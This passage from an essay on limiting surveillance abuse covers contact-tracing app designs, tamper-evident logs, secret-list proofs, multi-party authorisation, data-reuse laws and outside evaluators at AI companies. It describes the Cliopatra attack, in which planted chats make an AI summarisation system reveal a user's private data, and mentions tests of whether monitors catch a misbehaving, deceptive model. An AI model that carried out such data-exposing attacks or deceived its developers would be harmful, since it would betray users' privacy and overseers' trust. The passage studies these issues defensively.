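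In April 2021, the health service in England and Wales tried to widen the system's use with an app update that would have asked users who tested positive to share the list of venues they had visited. Apple and Google blocked the update because their rules prohibit apps that use the system from collecting location data (Meyer, 2021, *Apple and Google flex privacy muscles*).

Apple and Google blocked the update by refusing to distribute it through the app stores they controlled. The update would have worked, so cryptography had little to do with that result. The companies also overruled an elected government that wanted the data for public health and would have asked users' permission, which is a much more sympathetic request than a police search. Silicon Republic's *Why have Apple and Google blocked the NHS Covid app update?* notes that Scotland launched a similar check-in system without breaking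 the rules, by using a separate app. A government can therefore build a central record alongside a privacy-preserving system without changing that system.

### What the phone-based design gave up

The philosophers White and van Basshuysen argue that keeping the data on phones made contact tracing too slow. People can spread Covid before they have symptoms, so an app would ideally warn their contacts as soon as symptoms appear, without waiting for a test. Many of those warnings would be false alarms, but a central server could identify some of them by following the contacts over time. If a man with a cough reports himself and none of his 20 contacts falls ill, he probably had a cold, and they can leave quarantine early. The Apple and Google system can't do this because no server has a record of who the contacts are.

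TraceTogether, as Balakrishnan described it in 2020, also acted only after a positive test, so Singapore accepted the risks of central records without getting this benefit. Officials did get a list of people they could call. The health ministry estimates that it issued about 600,000 quarantine orders, with TraceTogether supplementing ordinary contact tracing. With the Apple and Google system, officials didn't know whom the phones had warned and couldn't check whether those people stayed at home.

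The phone-based design was still useful. Kendall, Tsallis and colleagues estimate in *Epidemiological impacts of the NHS COVID-19 app in England and Wales* (2023) that the app prevented about 1 million cases and 9,600 deaths in its first year. The plausible range for cases is wide, from 450,000 to 1.4 million, partly because the researchers had to make assumptions about how closely people followed the app's advice. Nobody has measured how many more cases a less private, central system would have prevented in the same country.

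Singapore can't say how many cases its TraceTogether app identified. When a member of parliament asked in 2026, the Ministry of Health replied that it had deleted the detailed records (MOH's *Assessing TraceTogether's Contribution to COVID-19 Contact Tracing*, 2026). The programme had cost about 180 million Singapore dollars.

### Audit logs that reveal tampering

Many monitoring systems can't avoid creating a central record, so their designers have to control what people do with it. A tamper-evident log shows whether anyone has changed or deleted an entry. The usual method links the entries with ordinary hashes, which change completely if anyone alters the text:

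hash of entry *n* = *H*(hash of entry *n* − 1, text of entry *n*)

In a hash-chained log, each hash depends on its own entry and all the entries before it. Suppose a log has 10,000 entries, and the operator sends the latest hash to a court every evening. If an employee later deletes entry 500, every hash from there on changes, and the last one no longer matches the court's hash. The employee can recalculate the chain but can't alter the court's copy. The court needs only a few dozen bytes a day to make this check, though it should also keep a copy of the entries, because it can't recover a deleted entry from a hash.

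This protects against insiders who cover their tracks. It doesn't help if the reason given for a search is false, nobody reads the log, or a new law makes the search legal, and it can't reveal a search that was never logged. To prevent unlogged searches, engineers can make the monitoring system require a receipt from an independent log before it runs a search or starts a tap. An intruder who rewrites the software, as the Athens wiretappers did, could remove that requirement unless a separate machine enforces it.

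In 2015 a public log helped Google discover an unauthorised website certificate, the credential a browser uses to check that a site is genuine. Google's Chrome browser had begun that year to withhold its highest level of recognition from certificates that weren't in a public tamper-evident log. In September Google found an entry for a google.com certificate it had never requested, which the security company Symantec had issued during an internal test. The log worked because Chrome gave companies a reason to log every certificate and Google was checking for its own name. The case is only a partial guide to logging wiretaps, because it involved a mistake rather than an attack, and anyone may read a certificate log, whereas a wiretap log has to stay secret.

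*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a device that hashes the network traffic going into and out of a group of chips in an AI data centre. An inspector can later choose a hash, have a separate facility rerun the corresponding work and see whether the result matches. The developer and the inspector have to agree on how much traffic goes into each hash. Hashing every network packet separately keeps each check small but produces an enormous number of hashes. A single hash for a month's traffic takes almost no space, but checking it would mean rerunning a month of work.

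In the paper's simple version, the developer keeps a readable dictionary of all inputs and outputs, to show which ones produced each hash. This spares the inspector from holding people's conversations, but the developer has to keep them for as long as the inspector might ask about them. The dictionary would be as attractive to thieves and litigants as any other usage log.

### Proofs about a secret list

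Critics of Apple's photo-scanning plan objected that outsiders could not see which images were on the list. Apple couldn't simply publish it, since that would help criminals avoid detection. Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer (2023), in *Public Verification for Private Hash Matching*, designed three ways for the public to check such a system while the list stays secret:

- Outside groups certify that they approve the list.
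- The company proves that a particular lawful picture is not on it.
- Users eventually find out if the system has wrongly matched one of their pictures.

These checks usually rely on a *commitment*, a short value that the company calculates from the whole list and publishes. The value doesn't reveal the entries, but the company can't change an entry without changing the value. If child protection organisations sign the commitment, a phone can reject any list that lacks their signatures.

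The company can prove that a photo's hash is absent from its secret list. Suppose it has sorted its hashes by size and committed to that order, and a newspaper asks about a protest photo whose hash is 2,400. The company shows that 2,150 and 2,907 are next to each other on the list. If the photo's hash were on the list, it would be between them. This version reveals two entries, so a practical system would use a *zero-knowledge proof*, which lets the company prove that two such neighbours exist without showing them.

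The newspaper has to know which picture to ask about. Suppose a government has secretly added 100 protest posters out of 10 million in circulation. A campaign group that tests 1,000 posters at random has about a 1% chance of finding one of the 100. It would do better testing the best-known posters, but a government looking for a small group might choose obscure ones.

The hashing also weakens the proofs. Many detectors treat near matches as matches, so proving that one exact hash is absent may not be enough. The outside groups might also approve a doctored image like the one in Jain and colleagues' attack, because it looks like a genuine entry. Scheffler and colleagues accept that technology alone can't fully settle whether to trust the list or the software.

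These methods address only changes to the target list. They don't prevent theft, and a legislature could replace the groups that approve the entries. No public case shows anyone trying to get a forbidden entry past such a proof.

An AI company could publish a cryptographic commitment to the written policy that its misuse detector follows and ask outsiders to sign each version. Proofs that the policy omits a particular subject would be much less useful here, because a policy against "extremism" might cover a protest without mentioning it.

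### Reporting only on groups

Some monitoring doesn't need to identify anyone. Anthropic built a system called Clio, which it described in December 2024, to learn how people use its chatbot without having staff read their conversations:

1. An AI model notes features of each conversation, such as its subject and language.
2. Software puts similar conversations into groups.
3. A model writes a title and a short description for each group, with instructions to leave out private details.
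4. Clio discards groups that are too small, and a model checks the remaining descriptions for anything that might identify someone.
5. Staff browse the groups, from broad subjects down to narrow ones.

An employee can't use Anthropic's Clio to open an ex-girlfriend's chats, but the tool can still help with safety. Anthropic used it to find a network of accounts producing spam to manipulate search engines, even though no single conversation had looked like a violation.

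However, Anthropic had to identify those accounts to act against them. The company has said that when it runs Clio for some safety investigations, it keeps the links to accounts and applies stricter access rules. In that mode, Clio is a misuse detector, and the protection comes from the access rules. Someone could switch from anonymous research to tracing accounts without changing much of the software.

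A description of a group can also harm its members without naming any of them. If an employer learned from a report that workers at a certain warehouse were asking how to form a union, it might punish the whole shift. Two reports can reveal more than either does alone. If the number asking rises from 40 to 41 in the week that one new worker starts, the employer can guess who the extra person is.

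Differential privacy limits this second problem by adding random noise to the counts. It guarantees that including or leaving out one person changes the probability of any published result by at most a factor of *e*^ε, where the operator chooses ε. If ε is 0.1, the factor is about 1.1, so the employer learns very little from a count of 41. Clio relies on minimum group sizes and a model's judgement, and offers no such guarantee.

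*Cliopatra* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) describes an attack in which someone plants specially written chats in a system like Clio so that its output reveals private information about a particular user. The researchers tested the attack on synthetic data, not real users, but it shows that summaries of groups can expose an individual.

Clio also leaves the underlying conversations in the usage log. A thief can still steal them, and a court can still demand 20 million of them. The contact-tracing app in England and Wales went further by limiting what it collected. It sent each risky half-hour of contact to the server as a separate packet, with nothing linking packets from the same person. Ferretti, Wymant and colleagues (2023), in *Digital measurement of SARS-CoV-2 transmission risk from 7 million contacts*, had to work out which packets probably belonged together, and couldn't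 tell where people had met. They still found that the chance of a reported infection initially rose by 1.1 percentage points for each hour of exposure, and that households accounted for about 6% of contacts but 40% of transmissions.

The British researchers learned more from data without names than Singapore can now learn from the detailed records it deleted.

### Requiring several parties to agree

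With multi-party authorisation, a system reveals data or obeys a command only if several independent parties approve. One way to enforce this is to split a secret key. Suppose the key is 7. A computer picks a random number, say 3, and uses it to draw the line *y* = 7 + 3*x*. It then gives each party one point on the line:

| Party | *x* | *y* |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 10 |
| B | 2 | 13 |
| C | 3 | 16 |

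Any two parties can reconstruct the line. A and B see that *y* rises by 3 when *x* rises by 1, so at *x* = 0, *y* is 10 − 3 = 7, which is the key. A party with only one point learns nothing about the key, because lines through that point can have any value at *x* = 0. A curve that takes three points to determine would require three parties. Real systems use far larger numbers and a different kind of arithmetic, and some let the parties sign a command jointly without assembling the key.

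Requiring more approvals blocks more improper requests but also more proper ones. Suppose each of five parties independently approves 10% of improper requests and refuses 10% of proper ones. If any three can approve a request, about 0.9% of improper requests succeed and about 0.9% of proper ones fail. If all five must agree, only one improper request in 100,000 succeeds, but 41% of proper requests fail. These figures don't hold if one government can order all five to sign, or if a requester can deceive them all with the same story.

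In Germany, deception defeated a safeguard that required two parties to consent before data was unlocked. Restaurants and bars used an app called Luca to record their guests' details, which could be unlocked only if both the venue and the local health office consented, according to DW's *German police under fire for misuse of COVID app* (2022). In November 2021, a man was fatally injured in a fall after leaving a restaurant in Mainz, and the police wanted witnesses. According to reports cited in Murphy's *Germany’s Covid tracing app data used illegally by police* (2022), the health office simulated an infection at the restaurant at the police's request. The police then contacted 21 potential witnesses.

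It is unclear from the reports whether the restaurant knew that there was no infection. The system released the data as it would have in a real outbreak, because decryption required two approvals, whether or not the stated reason was true. The encryption did offer some protection against simpler demands. Luca's developer said it often received police requests and routinely denied them, and DW knew of no other case in which the police had obtained the data. Germany's official Corona-Warn-App had no central guest list for the health office to unlock. The government describes the app in a reply to the Bundestag (2022) as decentralised and sparing with data.

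Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose multi-party authorisation for AI chips. A guarantee processor beside each chip would enforce a set of rules, and states would have to agree before anyone could update those rules. No government acting alone could then add a restriction or use the system to cut off a rival. Aarne and Petrie also consider letting a supermajority of states approve changes, with a baseline set of rules as a fallback and a kind of bill of rights.

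States would also have to trust the processor. Aarne and Petrie suggest that two blocs that can't agree on one design could each make their own processor and pass everything through both. The device would lock if the outputs differed, so a back door in one processor would be useless unless the other had it too. They think this might raise the cost of the security equipment from 5% to 10% of the chip's price, and that this would be tolerable.

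However, if the device locks whenever the processors disagree, either bloc could shut it down by building a processor that deliberately produces a wrong output when it receives a hidden signal. The paired design is therefore much better at preventing secret permissions than secret shutdowns, and a country that buys foreign chips may worry more about shutdowns.

Inspectors could look for tampering by taking apart a random sample of finished devices. If they examine a fraction *p* of them, and someone has tampered with *n*, the chance of catching at least one is

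1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If inspectors examine one device in 1,000, they have a 63% chance of catching an attacker who has tampered with 1,000 devices, but only a 1% chance if the attacker has tampered with ten. Aarne and Petrie note that stealing a powerful AI model might take only one compromised device, and the chance of finding that one is 0.1%. Sampling would work best against a state trying to cheat on a large scale.

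No state has deployed such a system, so nobody has tried to abuse one. If it worked as intended, it would stop a thief with one key, a rogue official or a single government, but not a group of states that all wanted to misuse the chips for the same purpose.

### What to delete and what to keep

Separating what a monitoring system collected from the record of who used it mostly resolves the conflict between deleting data early and keeping good records. Engineers can delete the calls, chats or contacts within weeks to protect people from thieves, courts and new laws. They can keep the audit log for years because it can help identify intruders, as the lost Athens logs might have done.

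Storage costs no longer justify deleting the log. If each entry takes 500 bytes and staff make 10,000 searches a day, ten years of entries take up about 18 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick.

Because the audit log also lists the people searched for, the operator should encrypt each target's name or number separately and split the key between, say, a judge and an inspector. Auditors could still read who made each search, when, on what authority and how much data it returned. Hashing phone numbers would not be enough, because a modern graphics card can hash all 10 billion possible ten-digit numbers in seconds and find the matches.

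Some data has to be kept longer. When Singapore deleted its contact-tracing data in early 2024, it kept the data related to a murder case because the person convicted might challenge the verdict many years later, according to MDDI's *Discontinuation of TraceTogether and SafeEntry* (2024). The exception is sensible and covers only that case.

Singapore's government promised in 2021 to log which officers accessed contact-tracing data. It has not said in later statements whether it kept those logs. Without them, outsiders can't check that the police asked for the data only once. The government could also have kept a few totals, such as how many infected people the app had found first, without keeping anyone's name.

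### Which designs address which routes

In the table below, "tested" means someone actually attempted the abuse and the outcome is public. "Argued" means the design should prevent or expose the abuse, but no public case has tested it. "Absent" means the design offers no real protection against that route. Log reviews caught NSA staff making improper searches, but the table doesn't count this as a test of tamper-evident logs because the NSA hasn't said whether its logs were tamper-evident.

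| Design | Hijacking the collection point | Stealing the stored data | Insider misuse | Widening the mandate | Changing the target list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contact records kept on phones | Absent | Argued | Argued | Tested: held in April 2021, through app-store rules | Absent |
| Tamper-evident audit logs | Argued, if nothing can run without an entry | Absent | Argued | Absent | Argued, if the log covers changes to the list |
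| Proofs about a secret list | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Argued |
| Reports on groups only | Absent | Argued, if the operator deletes the raw data | Argued, but a laboratory attack got round it | Argued, if the operator deletes the raw data | Absent |
| Multi-party authorisation | Argued | Argued | Tested: failed in Mainz | Argued | Argued |

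## Laws and institutions that limit capture and reuse

Toll Collect, the company that runs Germany's motorway toll for trucks, keeps records of which trucks drove where and when. It has to be able to read them to send out bills, so encryption can't keep them from the police, but a statute bars police access. Detectives and ministers began asking for the data before the toll started, and the ban survived every attempt to lift it over the next fifteen years.

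The toll statute is an example of purpose limitation, a legal rule that data collected for one purpose may not be used for another. Its survival needs explaining, because the police have more power to demand data than a thief or a prying employee does, and lawmakers can repeal the rule at any time.

### Truck tolls in Germany

Germany began charging trucks by the kilometre in January 2005. A unit in the cab uses satellite positioning to work out which stretches of motorway the truck has used, and cameras on gantries photograph passing vehicles to catch drivers who haven't paid.

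The original law of 2002 allowed the operator to use the data only for the toll. In 2003 a local court in Gummersbach nevertheless ordered the operator to give the police data about a stolen truck, because it thought the general rules of criminal procedure still applied. Parliament responded in 2004 by adding a sentence to the law that forbids anyone to transmit, use or seize the data under any other law. In 2006 a regional court in Magdeburg refused investigators access because of that sentence.

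Singapore's promise about TraceTogether and Australia's list of authorised agencies both failed because neither dealt expressly with the general powers that police and courts already had. Without such a provision, one of those powers will probably prevail over a purpose limit.

Politicians continued to press for police access to the toll data. Wolfgang Schäuble called for an exception for serious crimes soon after he became interior minister in 2005. Several years later, a truck driver fired hundreds of shots at other vehicles on German motorways. Federal police couldn't use the toll data to find him, so they set up their own number-plate readers along his likely routes and arrested him in 2013. The interior minister at the time then proposed opening the toll data during coalition talks, but the parties dropped the idea. Police and state politicians tried again after data from Austria's truck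 toll helped identify the man who had killed a jogger near Freiburg in 2016.

The Austrian case shows that the ban has a real drawback. The motorway shootings show that a ban on reusing one database doesn't stop the police from building another. In that investigation, the police used a separate system to collect the plates of a great many innocent drivers. This was still narrower than opening the toll records, since the plate readers stood on only a few stretches of road and were used for one investigation.

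Changing the rule required winning a public vote in parliament, and several successive governments concluded that this wasn't worth the fight. The FCC's ruling on carriers' security, by contrast, lasted ten months because the next commissioners could withdraw it themselves.

### The census in wartime

By 1940 American law barred the Census Bureau from releasing anyone's individual answers. Congress lifted the ban in March 1942 with the Second War Powers Act, which let the commerce secretary give census data to any federal agency for use in the war.

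The bureau had already helped the army plan the removal of Japanese Americans, about 120,000 of whom the government sent to camps. It supplied tables of how many lived in each area. The tables named nobody, so supplying them didn't require a change in the law. For decades, officials maintained that the bureau had never released names. In 2007 the researchers William Seltzer and Margo Anderson published evidence that it had. In August 1943 the Treasury asked for a list of the Japanese Americans living in and around Washington, and within about a week the bureau sent it the names and addresses of 79 people.

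The wartime power lapsed in 1947 and the old rule came back. It has since faced some real demands:

- In 1961 the Supreme Court let a federal agency obtain the copies of census forms that a paper company had kept in its own files. Congress closed this gap the following year.
- In 1982 the court refused to let local governments see the bureau's address lists, which they wanted in order to challenge its population counts.

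In 2010 the Justice Department also concluded that the PATRIOT Act had not overridden census confidentiality. That legal opinion is weaker evidence than a refused demand for data would be.

The rule probably recovered for two reasons. Congress had lifted it through a temporary war measure, so nobody had to campaign for its return. The bureau also depends on truthful answers, so its staff have a motive to defend confidentiality. Neither reason stops the bureau from sharing tables about groups. In 2004 it emerged that the bureau had given the Department of Homeland Security counts of Arab Americans by city and postcode. The figures came from published data and supplying them was legal, but many Arab Americans were alarmed.

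### Tax records and immigration enforcement

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) also needs the trust of people who are in the country illegally, because it wants them to pay their taxes. Congress made tax records confidential in 1976, after the Nixon White House had tried to use them against its enemies. One exception lets the IRS share information for criminal investigations unrelated to tax. An agency requesting information under this exception must give the name and address of the taxpayer it is investigating, which is meant to stop it from searching the records without a specific target.

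In April 2025 the Treasury and the Department of Homeland Security agreed that ICE could use this exception to find people suspected of immigration crimes. The first legal challenge failed in May, when a judge declined to block the agreement because, as written, it did little more than repeat the statute.

The IRS then departed from the agreement. ICE asked about roughly 1.28 million people. In August, the IRS sent it about 47,000 addresses (Mark, *US Appeal Court rules that the IRS “unlawfully” shared 47,000 taxpayers’ addresses*, 2026). A judge later found that the IRS had broken the law more than 40,000 times. Some of ICE's requests had random numbers in place of the ZIP code, according to a Courthouse News summary posted by lamplighter (*DC Circuit Rules IRS Data Sharing Plan with ICE Unlawful*, 2026). The address requirement works only if the IRS rejects requests that don't meet it.

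In November 2025, a district court blocked the IRS from sharing taxpayer data with ICE, and three appeals judges unanimously upheld that decision on 8 September 2026 (Bramwell, *Appeals Court Upholds Block on IRS-ICE Taxpayer Data Sharing Agreement*, 2026). The appeals court found that the groups behind the lawsuit had standing, meaning a sufficient stake to sue, and that the arrangement probably violates the law (Law360, *DC Circ. Affirms Injunction Against IRS-ICE Data Sharing*). The ruling is preliminary, so the government could still win the case.

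The statute failed in August 2025 and began working again three months later, once a court enforced it. Poor data protected most of the 1.28 million people more than the law did, since the IRS said it could match only about 47,000 of them to its records. A court can order ICE not to use the addresses it received, but officers who have seen them may still remember them.

The three statutes had similar aims but quite different results. In Germany, the company holding the data was separate from the body that wanted it and had a clear legal reason to refuse. The census and tax offices belong to the same government as the agencies making the demands, so whether they refuse depends on officials whom a president can replace. AI companies are in the same position as the German company as long as the law gives them an equally clear reason to refuse.

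### Europe's rulings on phone and internet records

After the train bombings in Madrid and London, the European Union adopted a directive in 2006 that made phone and internet companies keep records of everyone's communications for six months to two years. The records covered who contacted whom, when and from where, but not what they said. An Irish campaign group and thousands of Austrians challenged the directive, and the EU's Court of Justice annulled it in 2014. The court objected that the directive applied to practically the whole population, including people with no conceivable link to crime.

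Many countries had their own laws that still required companies to store the data. The day after the ruling, the Swedish phone company Tele2 told its regulator that it would stop keeping the records. The regulator ordered it to continue, so Tele2 went to court and won in 2016, together with British campaigners. The court has since partly relaxed its limits on data retention.

| Ruling | What it allows or forbids |
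|---|---|
| *Digital Rights Ireland*, 2014 | Annuls the directive |
| *Tele2 Sverige and Watson*, 2016 | National laws may not make companies keep everyone's traffic and location data, even to fight serious crime |
| *La Quadrature du Net*, 2020 | They may do so for a limited, renewable period under a serious threat to national security; they may also require storage of everyone's IP addresses to fight serious crime |
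| *Commissioner of An Garda Síochána*, 2022 | The police may not use data stored for national security to investigate ordinary serious crimes |
| *La Quadrature du Net*, 2024 | Storage of IP addresses may also serve to fight minor offences, such as illegal file-sharing, under strict conditions |

An IP address identifies an internet connection. Investigators who find one in a website's records can ask the internet provider which customer was using it. The 2024 case concerned a French agency that sends warnings to people who share pirated films and music. The court accepted the system on condition that providers keep the different kinds of data strictly separate, so that nobody can combine them into a picture of someone's private life. An outsider would have to inspect the providers' databases to know whether they meet this technical requirement.

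Between 2020 and 2024 the court expanded the permitted purposes for storing everyone's IP addresses from serious crime to piracy, much as Cleanfeed expanded from blocking child abuse images to blocking pirated films. The court gave public reasons at each step, and it has not allowed general storage of location data for ordinary policing. The remaining limits are weaker than the rule campaigners thought they had won in 2016.

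Governments have also adapted to the rulings. France has issued a new one-year order every year since 2021, each time citing a threat to national security, so its companies have never stopped storing the data. In Ireland, Graham Dwyer challenged the law under which the police had obtained phone records that helped convict him of murder. The EU court agreed with him about the law in 2022, but the Irish Supreme Court upheld his conviction in 2024. Lawsuits by small campaign groups, a phone company and Dwyer have maintained this safeguard, but they have not stopped governments from looking for exceptions.

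The rulings limit what a government can force companies to store. They do not cover an AI provider that keeps its customers' chats for its own reasons, although European data protection law requires the provider to justify the storage.

### What happens when a power expires

When a surveillance power has an expiry date, its supporters need a majority to keep it, rather than its opponents needing one to repeal it.

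Section 215, the American law that the NSA used to collect phone records in bulk, always had an expiry date. Congress extended it several times before 2013, while the bulk collection was still secret and many members didn't know what they were renewing. The expiry date did very little to limit the collection until members learned about it from Edward Snowden's leak.

The next deadline was 1 June 2015. By then the privacy board had called the programme illegal, and in May a federal appeals court agreed. The House passed a reform bill by a large majority, but the Senate could not agree on the bill or a simple extension, and the power lapsed. Two days later the Senate passed the bill. The USA Freedom Act ended bulk collection that November and left the records with the phone companies. The NSA could request the records of a particular target, everyone in contact with the target, and everyone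 in contact with those people.

The narrower power still produced a great deal of data. In 2018 the NSA had 11 targets and received about 434 million records, counting duplicates, or 39 million per target. Following a target's contacts for two steps can produce that many. If a phone is in contact with 200 others, and each of those with another 200, two steps reach 40,000 phones. At 1,000 calls and texts each, that makes 40 million records.

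The NSA shut the programme down in early 2019 for practical reasons. The year before, it had deleted everything it had collected under the new law, because phone companies had sent it records it had no right to receive. The privacy board reported in February 2020 that the programme had cost about $100 million and had only twice given the FBI information it didn't already have.

Section 215 lapsed again on 15 March 2020. The House and Senate had each voted to renew it in some form but couldn't agree on a text, and President Trump threatened a veto. Lack of demand explains the end of the phone programme, but the FBI still wanted other parts of the law, which covered many kinds of business records, and those lapsed because of the deadlock. Congress had still not restored the old power five years later, though investigations begun before the deadline could continue to use it.

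An expiry date can also pass with little effect. Section 702's did in 2026, because a court had already approved another year of collection. The drafters of an AI monitoring law would have to specify what happens to collection, and to the data already stored, after the law expires.

### An overseer that lost its quorum

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board supplied much of the evidence against the phone-records programme. Such an overseer needs access to the system, staff who understand it, the power to publish, and members the government can't easily dismiss. The board had the first three to a useful degree. It could read classified records, its members included the computer scientist Edward Felten, and the law required it to publish as much as secrecy allowed, though the agencies decided what was secret.

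Its members were much less protected from removal. The law gives the five members six-year terms but doesn't specify when a president may remove them. In January 2025 the White House told the three Democratic members to resign, then dismissed them when they didn't. That left one Republican member, two short of a quorum. Two of the dismissed members sued. In May a judge ruled that the president had no right to remove them, but an appeals court suspended the ruling that summer.

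Some of the board's work continued, including its review of compliance with the Section 702 rules. But a board without a quorum can't formally start new investigations or adopt reports. It also loses the disagreement that made its findings credible. When its members split three to two over whether the phone-records programme was legal, readers could compare both sides' reasons.

Slow appointments can disable an overseer, just as dismissals can. The same board had no working membership between 2008 and 2012, because presidents were slow to nominate people and the Senate was slow to confirm them. The NSA collected phone records in bulk throughout that period. Britain gives its surveillance commissioners stronger formal protection against dismissal, since a prime minister normally needs the approval of both houses of Parliament to remove one early. No prime minister has publicly tried to do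 so, so that protection is untested.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

No public body has comparable access to AI companies. In late 2026, two of these companies began admitting outside evaluators under contract. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had promised in September to give such evaluators "employee-like access", and Sam Altman of OpenAI said his company would do the same.

Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, so it will show the evidence to outsiders and let them publish their conclusions. It began with METR, a nonprofit that assesses the risks of advanced AI models. Six METR staff received desks, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk team. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require redactions in certain categories and decides what falls into those categories,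 according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

OpenAI chose METR and three others: Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers; Transluce, a nonprofit research lab; and Goodfire, a company that analyses the inner workings of models. Their access is narrower. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its terms are not comparable to employee-like access.

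| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| What they can see | Most internal tools and systems | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and staff | A handful of models, selected tests and past transcripts |
| What the company can remove | Material in set categories | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models |
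| Right to describe the limits | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The redaction rights have already had one serious test. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. For this report, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, which is broader than the categories it had announced in October. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and tell readers how much was missing.

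A committee of the British House of Commons then asked about the redactions. On 4 December Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, White (2026), declined to give it the full report or the missing information, and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". So METR's right to disclose the redactions held, but the public and Parliament have to take the underlying evidence on trust. Anthropic's reason may be genuine, but a company hiding something embarrassing could give the same reason, and only METR could tell the difference.

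The main difficulty at OpenAI is access. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, according to a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. EconoTimes's *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that by 4 December Apollo was saying OpenAI had narrowed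 the pilot, which might prevent a firm answer to its main questions.

### Whether evaluators look for misuse of monitoring

None of the published terms include checking whether a company misuses what it knows about its customers. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists "monitoring systems" among the subjects, but these systems watch AI models for bad behaviour. METR plans to test whether OpenAI's monitors catch a misbehaving model, not whether an employee has looked up an ex-girlfriend's chats or someone has added protesters to a misuse detector's target list.

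Anthropic's terms would make such a check difficult even if METR wanted to try. According to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, the company withholds only a few things from METR's six-person team, including customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture of its models. The exclusion of customer data is sensible, because letting six more people read private conversations would create the risk that an auditor is supposed to reduce. But an evaluator could do much of the job without the conversations, by reading an audit log with customers' names encrypted and comparing successive versions of the detector's written policy.

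In his original description of the role, Amodei wanted evaluators to verify that a company keeps its "safety practices and commitments" and to report incidents. A promise about who may read users' chats could count as such a commitment, but the contract would have to include it.

Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Those examiners have legal authority, and a bank can't remove them. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke, and points to social ties between METR's staff and employees of AI companies. Measured against the four requirements for an overseer, METR has expertise and a good deal of access, but its power to publish is qualified and its tenure depends on the company it assesses. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments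 could support evaluators' funding, access and independence.
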